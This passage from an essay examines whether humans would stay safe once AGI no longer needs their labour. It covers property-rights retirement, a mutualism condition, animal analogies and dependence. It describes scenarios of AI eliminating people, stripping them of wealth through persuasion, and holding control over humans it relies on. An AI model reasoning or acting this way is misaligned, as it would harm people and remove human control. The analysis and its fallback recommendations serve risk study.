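Clark gives two reasons why unskilled workers have fared much better than horses. People are good at handling objects, and their social intelligence makes them useful for selling things and serving customers. He warns that cheaper computing might eventually make both abilities less valuable. Chatbots have out-persuaded trained canvassers, which suggests that the social advantage is already shrinking, but people still have the advantage in handling objects in most workplaces.

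A human partner can even become a burden. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "supremacy" for the point at which removing people from an industry would increase its output. Chess has already passed it, since a human working with a chess program can at best defer to it on every move. Past this point, people's work no longer justifies the trouble of dealing with them or the cost of their food.

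### Living on savings

Unlike horses, people can own things. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Robin Hanson that relies on this difference. Young workers could band together and take retired people's savings, but they generally don't, because everyone benefits from a legal system that protects property. If AGIs had similar reasons to uphold the law, humanity could retire on a small fraction of the world's wealth, even if nobody needed human labor.

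This is a better hope than comparative advantage because it doesn't require human labour to be worth anything, but it does require the law to remain effective. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that AGIs might eliminate humans and trade with a better partner instead. AGIs could also ruin people legally, by talking them into bad bargains until they owned almost nothing.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* states a condition that such arrangements have to meet while the AI doesn't care about people for their own sake:

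AI's dependence on humans + AI's cost of conflict > share of resources that humans need

As AI learns to manage without people, the first term and AI's gains from trading with people both fall towards zero. People are then safe only if an AI would lose more by fighting them than it would gain by taking their resources. The paper accepts that laws would protect people if they still bound AIs after people had lost their leverage, but it would be difficult to find anyone to enforce them.

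### Getting along without needing each other

There is also an optimistic case that doesn't depend on AI needing people very much. Creatures with different goals often settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily there. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and most people rarely think about plankton.

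On this view, greater capability doesn't make an AGI more likely to destroy humans, because it also makes it easier to cooperate with them or avoid them. People don't use ants to inspect pipes, partly because they can't explain the job to them. An AGI could talk to people, so it might find many more opportunities for cooperation than humans have found with other animals. It would also have reason to avoid war, since even a much weaker opponent can do a lot of damage when it is desperate.

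This argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would attack people simply because it could, but it is less convincing as an estimate of the odds. People leave jellyfish alone largely because they have little use for the places where jellyfish live. Humans live on land and use energy that an AI might want, so they are more like animals in a rainforest that farmers are clearing. Mutual benefit between very unequal partners can also amount to domestication. A pet cat may well be better off than a wild one, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has kittens.

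In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer such hopes by arguing that happy, healthy, free people are hardly ever the most efficient means to anything. Doctors who work with an AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of perspectives, it could design many different AI minds, which could be more varied than humans and use less energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think people go wrong by starting with an outcome they like and inventing reasons why an AI would want it.

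This argument works well against the claim that an AI would keep people because they were useful, but it doesn't cover an AI that cared about people even slightly. In an economy thousands of times larger than today's, feeding everyone might take so little of the total output that a little goodwill would be enough for the AI to do it. That protection would come from the AI's values, though, and premise 3 is not supposed to depend on them.

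### Being needed and being controlled

Even if AI systems had a lasting need for many people, that wouldn't necessarily keep those people free. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, which gave the owners a reason to prevent escapes. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while relying on humans for important physical tasks. The workers with earpieces would be in roughly this position if they couldn't take the earpieces off.

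Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to help and can hold out longer than whoever needs them. An AI might run a city's water supply, hospitals and food deliveries while relying on human technicians to replace its worn-out chips. Each side would need the other, but the AI could hold out much longer. If the technicians went on strike, it would lose capacity gradually over several years, whereas the shops would be empty within a week if the AI stopped work.

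*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation could keep formal authority over an AI but become unable to do without it, like the farmers with their automated irrigation. The paper recommends keeping trained staff, independent fallback systems and tested procedures for switching to them. A hospital that practises working without its AI for a week each year can switch it off at much less risk than one that has never tried.
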